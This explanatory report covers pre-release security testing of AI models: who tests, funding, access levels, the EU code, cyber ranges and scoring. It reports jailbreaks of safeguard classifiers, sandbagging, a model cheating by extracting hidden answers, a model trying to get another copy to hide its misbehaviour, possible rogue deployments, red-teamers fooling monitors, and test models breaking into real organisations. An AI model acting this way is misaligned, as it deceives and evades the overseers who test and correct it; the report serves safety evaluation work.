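# Security testing of AI models before release: simulated attacks, access to developers and confidentiality

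## What security testing before release is and who does it

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. To test security, testers instruct the model to break into simulated computer networks, which shows how useful it would be to a criminal or a hostile state. They also try to get past the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping such people. The large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do some of this testing themselves and give some to outside companies, non-profits and government institutes. Most of these outside testers started work around 2023, but few people beyond the field had heard of them until the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations.

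### Basic terms

In this field, a model is a program that takes in text and produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. A model can only produce text by itself, so engineers make an agent by connecting the model to tools. A second program reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it and feeds the results back as new input, repeatedly. An agent can scan a network, list the machines that respond, write an attack program, run it and, if it fails, try another.

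The test environment consists of the machines, network, accounts, tools and instructions the model works with during a test. It usually includes a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop a program from reaching anything outside it. A run is one attempt at one task. Each run leaves a transcript, a record of the model's actions and often of its written reasoning, which testers read to find out how the model succeeded or why it failed.

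Developers add safeguards to block misuse. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers for forbidden content), and monitor accounts for suspicious use. At release, they publish a system card, a document that reports tests of the model. An outside tester's findings often reach the public as a short passage in that card.

### Attack ability and the strength of safeguards

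A security test can measure how much harm a model could do as an attacker or how well its safeguards hold up under attack. Testing companies tend to sell both kinds of test. For example, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, by the company Irregular, describes simulations that measure a model's potential for misuse in cyber operations and its resilience when attackers target it.

To measure how well a model can attack, the tester has it act as the attacker. *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, by the New York Times reporter Sheera Frenkel, describes a typical test at the company Irregular, which instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack, tells it that the environment is safe, and tells it to do whatever the goal requires. Irregular then scores how effectively the model hacks the target. Some tasks are impossible by design, and for those the score depends on the techniques the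 model tries.

People test safeguards by attacking them. In one exercise, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, the British and American government institutes attacked several versions of the classifiers around Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Among other weaknesses, they found universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past the safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic changed the system's design in response. The American institute also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, these flaws let an outsider control a session remotely and impersonate the user. The institute's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

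Testers usually measure attack ability on a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to attack scores zero even if it could have carried out the attack, so a test with refusals in place can understate the model's ability. Refusals can also fail, because a user may find a jailbreak or a thief who has copied the weights may train the refusals away. The developer therefore needs to know what the model can do without safeguards in order to decide how strong they must be. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a US government announcement of May 2026, says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for national security tests.

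The resulting score is for a version of the model that no customer can buy, and readers of a system card can easily misread it. Judging whether a model is fit for release requires measuring both its attack ability and its safeguards, because a model with high attack ability may still be fit for release if its safeguards hold, and one with weak safeguards may be harmless because it cannot do much. Reducing the safeguards also creates a practical risk, since testers connect the least restrained version of the model to their networks.

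### Who the testers are and who pays them

Developers have their own red teams, a term from military exercises for staff who play the enemy. These employees can test every intermediate version of a model and read its internal documentation, which few outsiders can do. They are also paid by a company that wants to release the model, which is a potential conflict of interest.

Irregular is the best-known commercial tester. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher who is now its chief executive, and Omer Nevo, its chief technology officer, founded the Tel Aviv company. It started in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Frenkel put its staff at roughly 45 in August 2026, and a month later Nevo gave a figure of 50 in an interview in Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). In September 2025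 the company announced $80 million of investment, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), which advised on the deal, describes the sum as combined seed and Series A funding, the first two stages of a start-up's funding. Irregular reported annual revenue in the millions at the time. A further round, led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital at a valuation of $1.5 billion, had not yet closed in late September 2026.

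Irregular's customers include Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to Globes, and the company also names the UK government as a partner. Nevo said in September 2026 that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients". But OpenAI had already cited Irregular's evaluations in its 2025 system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind researchers had used its platform for a paper, so some of these relationships may have begun as collaborations and become contracts later. By the company's own account, it has deepened its work with the leading developers despite their disclosures about escaped models, which concerned Irregular's environments. In commercial testing, the developer rather than the public decides whether to keep using a testing company.

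Gray Swan, which grew out of AI safety research at Carnegie Mellon University, works mainly on safeguards. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's funding announcement, reports a $40 million investment round, more than 20 customers and mentions in 11 recent system cards. Gray Swan offers developers private red-teaming before a release. It also pays outsiders cash prizes for finding new weaknesses in AI models through its Arena, a standing competition with more than 15,000 participants. The company uses the recorded attacks to train the protective software it sells. It therefore earns money both from finding weaknesses and from protecting against them, which is common in computer security. This gives it no reason to play down its findings in general, though it may have reasons to be tactful about a particular customer.

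Among the non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has the strictest rules about money. It is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and declines donations that employees of the leading developers make or direct. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and the UK's government institute is among its donors. Developers do give METR free use of their models, in quantities that METR calls significant. METR also depends on their cooperation, since a developer that dislikes a report can decline to take part in the next one.

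Apollo Research used to belong to the same group. It studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. As a non-profit, it was funded partly by grants, including $2,178,700 that the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because demand for its tests was growing faster than it thought a non-profit could meet. Venture investors paid for a new product division, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, while philanthropy continues to fund part of the research. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved a board seat for a director independent of the company and its funders.

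Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so their testers do not depend on developers for income, but they do answer to politicians. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes itself as a start-up inside government with priority access to the top models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The same story reports that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared for the independence of its findings, while others thought the move might bring it more money and standing.

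### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, partnered with Apollo Research, and hosted an AI Safety Summit. At the summit, Apollo demonstrated a model that, in a sandbox, made an insider trade and then denied it. In the United States, under President Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with a new government institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in 2024 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

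The list of system cards in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* suggests that outside testing became more routine. It has three entries for 2024, all for OpenAI models, seven for 2025 and eight for 2026 up to mid-October. By then, it also included models from Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. This testing depended on the developers' consent. The White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but it was also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published it.

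### The case against testing only before release

By January 2025, most developers' safety policies were based mainly on requiring a model to pass its tests before release. That month, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticized this approach as too narrow. METR argued that much of the danger from AI begins as soon as a model exists, whereas cars are crash-tested and toys are tested for choking hazards before sale because the danger begins when customers use them.

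METR gave three reasons. Spies or criminals may steal the weights, and testing how the model treats customers does not prevent that. Employees may misuse a powerful model inside the company, where few people would know. And an agent working inside the company may pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines, possibly while training is still going on. METR also argued that a developer can end the risk from use by customers or staff by withdrawing the model, but the risk of theft begins once the weights exist and continues even if nobody trains or runs the model again. METR thinks a better comparison is with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which must take precautions long before anyone makes a product.

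METR wanted developers to keep testing models before release, which it called probably necessary but insufficient. It also wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, forecast the next model's abilities, secure the weights, monitor agents inside the company, and publish their rules for all this, with protection for whistleblowers. METR acknowledged that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft, and that openness reduces this protection.

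The argument is stronger the more a model can do while only its developer has it. In early 2025 METR had mostly reasoning to support that point, but evidence since then has favoured its view. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment, listed in METR's *Why donate?*, of the risks from agents that the companies use internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an attack by OpenAI's model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The attack came at a much earlier stage of development than outside testers usually see, so a test of the final version could not have caught the problem. The break-ins of 2026 also showed that the tests themselves can be dangerous, a risk missing from METR's list.

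Results from testing a half-trained model may not hold for the finished one. UK AISI has therefore proposed testing at several points: when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, when a developer adds new tools or other major features after release, and when outside research makes new abilities accessible. Developers would need to bring testers in sooner and keep them for longer.

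Testers learn most when a developer gives them access to unfinished models, versions without safeguards, training methods and internal records. Their central difficulty is that this is also the material the developer has most reason to keep from competitors and attackers. The more access testers get, the less they are usually free to publish. The American institute is an extreme case. It receives models stripped of safeguards, can test them in classified settings, and by August 2026 had stopped publishing its reports, for reasons it had not explained to Congress's satisfaction. Apollo Research has suggested that an independent party could examine the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. Developers can accept this more easily, but readers then have to trust the conclusion. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*,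 point out that testers have secrets too, such as test questions that lose their value once a developer has seen them.

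## How outside testers get access during a model's development

Only the developer has a model before its release, so an outside tester depends on the developer for access. The two agree beforehand on what the tester will see, for how long and on what terms. METR has tested some models without their developers' help, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, but it does so only after release, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

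### The steps of an engagement

The tester first signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer then shares information that it keeps from the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, under which an unreleased model's outputs and anything a tester discovers by using it are confidential. OpenAI also reviews what testers want to publish. It offers all testers compensation, either money or free use of its models, and says that this never depends on the results.

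The developer and the outside testers also have to agree on what the testers will do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes three roles in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): checking the developer's own tests, testing the model with the outsiders' own methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Checking can be the better choice when few outsiders could run the test themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained the model for harmful uses to estimate how far a malicious user could get. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to do this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the training process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

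The developer then chooses which version of the model to provide. It saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, and may give a tester an early one, the final one or both. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to act on the findings, though they may not hold for the finished model. For tests in which outsiders use their own methods, the Frontier Model Forum prefers models that are close to release or already released. Apollo Research objects that this misses the dangers of internal use that METR described, many of which depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. The two positions partly concern different dangers, since a near-final version is right for judging what customers could do with a model but comes too late for judging what the model might do inside the company.

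Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running at least thousands of simulations before a release, with a typical turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. Irregular tests at least two models, the one intended for release and a baseline for comparison, and varies the settings to cover different threats. The baseline helps testers judge how hard a new set of tasks is, which they need to know to interpret a score. They also need repeated runs because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model solves a task half the time, ten attempts estimate that rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and a thousand attempts reduce the error to about 1.6 points.

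The tester reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to do in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The developer first judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability defined in the developer's safety policy. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside findings can inform both judgements, but the tester may not see the internal results that the developer weighs alongside them. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). At release the developer summarises the outside tests in the system card, and some testers publish longer accounts of their own.

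### Forms of access

Most testers send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), the same kind of connection that customers' software uses. This is the safest arrangement for the developer because the weights stay on its computers. But testers see only the model's answers, and they can try only a tiny share of the possible requests. If a model fails a task, the tester may not be able to tell whether it lacked the ability, refused, or needed a better prompt.

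Developers can remove some of this uncertainty by giving testers a version of the model with reduced safeguards. One such version is the helpful-only model, which the developer trains to answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI has given models with and without safeguards to testers working on computer security and biology.

A model that recognises a test may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The result looks like a lack of ability, but the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may reveal the intention. Developers often hide the full reasoning from customers, so a tester needs special permission to read it.

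Internal documents let testers examine a developer's argument as well as its model. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used non-public material from Anthropic and concluded that its report did not adequately support this claim. Testing the model on more tasks might not have exposed this weakness, because it was in the reasoning from evidence to conclusion.

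Testers can learn about a company's practices by interviewing staff and working on the developer's premises. The engineers who run a monitoring system, for example, know which parts of the company it misses, while a document may describe only how it should work. Testers can also try to defeat the system. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. A METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

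### Access levels and the European code

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026 to give testers, developers and officials a common vocabulary. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Requests and answers, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning, classifiers on or off | Standing instructions and tools, topics covered in training, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
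| AL2, "grey-box" | Further training on the tester's data, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Activations, gradients, further training towards any goal, full access to classifiers | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, thresholds of filters | More than 20 business days |

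The technical items matter because they let a tester measure things that answers alone show only slowly or not at all. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and picking one. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these numbers. The probability of an entire answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

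P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who sees only the model's answers needs 10,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. With access to the probabilities the model assigns to that exact text, the tester can instead calculate how often the answer will appear. This helps less with simulated cyberattacks, which can succeed through a huge number of different command sequences, so testers still have to run the attacks.

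Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out abilities that prompting does not, for example by removing a model's tendency to refuse requests. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and researchers can search them for signs that it is performing below its ability. Gradients show how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output, so testers can search for attacks systematically instead of guessing.

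The levels are an attempt to define the vague term "appropriate" in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of the most powerful models. Developers who sign the code commit to giving outside testers appropriate access, information and time. Access can qualify as appropriate by following best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

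The code is more specific about time, describing at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as appropriate for most risks and methods. Its provision on monitoring after release also calls for giving outsiders the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that testers should get the same versions before release, since the costs and security risks are similar. This seems reasonable, though they acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways.

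Some outside tests have not met even the lowest access level. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given testers more than 20 business days, and no outside test of a closed model in which testers had white-box access. They thought developers could clearly provide AL2 access.

### What testers could conclude from thin and deep access

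METR's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how little testers can conclude from a limited engagement. METR had API access, its own knowledge of earlier models, and a small amount of additional information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

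METR did not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's ability because it had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model to fail reliably. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend in AI progress and on what Anthropic had told it. METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

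Later that month METR (2026) had better access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire, and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

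| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it again based this conclusion on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI.

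The incident reports gave METR information that the tasks could not, including accounts of the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But METR pointed out that if a later model misbehaves less often, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that testers cannot determine which in an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

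METR came closer to that kind of access in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, the pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it their most capable internal models and non-public information, including how they used those models themselves. METR could therefore examine a company rather than a single product, and ask whether AI agents working there could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without any human's knowledge or permission.

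METR assessed what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether the companies would stop them. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, and combined the results with incident reports and details of the companies' monitoring. It also drew on the three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which METR's researcher played a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but Anthropic would have caught the attack almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for them.

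METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR says the depth of its access let it set this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Part of the argument still depends on trusting the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the conclusion would not stay valid for long.

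In autumn 2026 developers began to give outside testers more continuous access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

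Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The access could help METR with the question it could not answer about GPT-5.6 Sol, since the team may be able to trace a change in behaviour to a change in training. The October announcement did not yet include any findings.

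OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participants: Apollo Research; METR; Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models; and Transluce, which builds tools for analysing agents. Each has a defined task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team will spend six weeks on OpenAI's premises reviewing the company's internal alignment tests.

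The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of testers but argued that the terms did not fulfil Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that testers get some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. METR's first assessment, for instance, covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine checkpoints, training records and monitoring alerts. This is far more access than it had for Mythos 5. But testers whose access is limited to a set scope may have to ask permission before following an unexpected clue into another part of the company, which testers with employee-like access can do without asking.

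### Government testing

Government institutes can bring secret knowledge of how states and criminals attack, which private testers usually lack. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside help is particularly useful in classified areas, where developers may not have the data or expertise to design a test. In May 2026 the American institute, CAISI, signed agreements with three more developers. NIST announced at the same time that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been renegotiated to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

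The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterward and joint research. They allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use threat information they could not show a developer's ordinary staff. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. NIST describes the resulting improvements by developers as voluntary.

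The two governments' testers have had unusually good access to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that when these testers attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers, the developers gave them several versions, details of the design and known weaknesses, and the scores that the classifiers assigned to requests. The scores, which an attacker with an ordinary account doesn't see, show a tester whether a rephrased request came closer to getting through, even if the classifier still blocked it.

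### Shortage of time and computing power

Testers say they are getting less time as models become harder to test. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say they now have days instead of weeks. Charnock and colleagues argue that with less than about three weeks, testers can usually find only obvious problems, using methods they already have. They cannot design tests for the new model or repeat the ones that went wrong. Additional information is also much less useful, because nobody has time to read it. Irregular's turnaround of two to three days is for a round of tests, and its whole period of access may be longer, but such a short turnaround leaves little time for anything unplanned.

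Computing power is also scarce. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, according to Axios, and quickly reach its request limit. Harder tests need longer runs, which use more of this allowance. The tasks can also be expensive to build. Chris Canal, chief executive of the testing company EquiStamp, said a customer wanted a benchmark based on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

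Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says these problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies choose whether to give access, Chan told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side". But developers also have practical reasons for their limits, since their staff must supervise the testers and a longer test can delay a release.

### Theft and leaks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of giving outsiders access. Attackers may steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it, learn how to bypass its safeguards or steal a tester's credentials. Testers may expose information by accident, or keep access after they should have lost it. The study comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and draws on workshops with developers, testers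 and security specialists. It was supported by Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give.

The risk grows with the depth of access. Charnock and colleagues point out that even log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and parts of its design, and activations and gradients reveal more. A tester that works for several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every file a tester opens, and reading rooms for the most sensitive documents.

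METR, an outside tester, had two security incidents in 2026. METR (2026) reports that in the March incident, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page. The researcher had written the software with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login. An attacker found the machine, asked an agent for the key to METR's account with a developer, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, but METR had received it free.

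METR was slow to notice the theft partly because its staff were used to very heavy use and frequent errors from usage limits, especially when testing unreleased models. Because METR had free credits, it also received no bill, and no spending limit cut the attacker off. The stolen key gave access only to public models. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have let the attacker use that model until someone cancelled the key, even though the weights would have stayed on the developer's computers.

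In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick staff. During the same period METR accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished test results. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it included some data from models with restricted access. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or taken any private data.

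METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated, and it later hired a head of security. Testers who work on a developer's premises and equipment avoid some of these dangers because the most sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building, but they depend on the developer for the machines that hold their evidence.

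## How a simulated cyberattack is built, run and scored

A simulated cyberattack starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what resources they have. Developers' safety policies are one source of threat models. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for computer security, the highest level in its policy, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. To test for the second ability, testers need a well-protected network with no prepared solution, and they must tell the model only the goal.

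Irregular built one of its scenarios around a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a production database (one that supports the company's live services). Irregular's partners and its own analysts had both identified this as an important risk. The model, acting for the employee, has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys (digital credentials), gather information about the environment that holds the data, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

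### Turning the threat into a task

The designers invent a company for the model to attack. Irregular normally checks that the name does not belong to a real company or website, though for this scenario it missed a little-known domain. The designers then build a network of simulated machines with accounts and data. In many tests they also plant a series of weaknesses, so they know a solution exists and can tell how far a model has got.

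The objective has to be something testers can check, such as retrieving a particular piece of data. Testers give the model instructions that include this objective and any limits on what it may attack. In the malicious-employee scenario, these instructions included the target's name and internal addresses. Designers also have to decide how much else to tell the model. Hints make a task easier, so two teams could get different scores on the same network by writing different instructions.

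The model also needs a machine to attack from, software to use there, and a limit on how long it may continue. UK AISI sets this limit in tokens, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives limits of 2.5 million for a short task and up to 100 million for a cyber range. Models were still making progress at the larger limit, so a score depends on the token limit as well as the model.

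### From a single task to a network of machines

Each capture-the-flag task tests a few skills on one target. Anthropic began its security tests in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). UK AISI uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, which cover skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

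By early 2025, UK AISI had concluded that such tasks were not enough. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that they lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. The institute therefore began to build cyber ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software.

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first surveying the network to controlling all of it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Even a model that is good at each separate skill can fail in a range, because it has to keep track of what it finds on one machine, use it on another, and recover when a step fails.

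### Success rates and partial credit

The simplest score is the share of runs in which the model reaches the objective. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs in April 2026. Ten runs are too few to estimate its true success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is about 7% to 65%.

Suppose the true rate is 30%. The probability of at least one success in ten independent tries is

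1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

An attacker who can try ten times without consequences will therefore almost certainly get in, while one who gets a single chance will usually fail. Either number may be the right one to report, depending on the threat model. For instance, if failed attempts alert the defenders, the attacker may not get ten tries.

Success also falls quickly as an attack gets longer. If an attack has five stages and the model completes each with a probability of 80%, it completes all five with a probability of

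0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If the model improves to 90% per stage, the overall rate rises to 59%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore appear as a sudden jump in the completion rate on a range. To complete a 32-step range 30% of the time, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step, if all steps were equally hard and independent. Real runs differ because a model can often retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others.

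Partial credit shows differences between models that never finish. UK AISI counts the steps completed, and a chart reproduced by The Decoder groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 without ever finishing. The attacker may get nothing of value until the end, so completing 22 of the 32 steps does not mean doing 69% of the damage. Partial credit is also harder to award when the designers have not planned a route.

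### Comparison with human time

Testers can make scores easier to interpret by comparing tasks with the time a human expert would need. UK AISI assigns such a time to each of its narrow tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This is a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which uses 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on UK AISI's measure was 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The next two leading models exceeded that trend.

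The human times are uncertain. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. UK AISI also points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

### Irregular's SOLVE score

Timing people is expensive, so Irregular devised SOLVE, a difficulty score that an expert can assign without anyone attempting the task. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* divides the work into reading the code, finding the flaw and developing a way to exploit it. The expert answers set questions about each part, such as how much code there is to read, and a formula turns the answers into a rating for that part from 0 to 10. A fourth rating covers specialised knowledge, such as cryptography.

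The overall score is close to the highest of the four ratings, so a task rated 2, 3, 8 and 1 scores roughly 8. This makes sense because one very hard part can stop an attacker even if the others are easy. Irregular classes a task as easy if it scores below 4, medium from 4 to 6.9, hard from 7 to 8.9, and expert at 9 or above. It wants to be able to say that a model reliably solves tasks at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7.

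Irregular compared SOLVE scores with results from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition with 2,073 registered teams. Across 16 tasks, SOLVE accounted for 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a task and 72% in how soon the first team did, both measured on logarithmic scales. Irregular considers SOLVE comparable to the organisers' difficulty labels. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one competition and a few tasks that Irregular chose itself.

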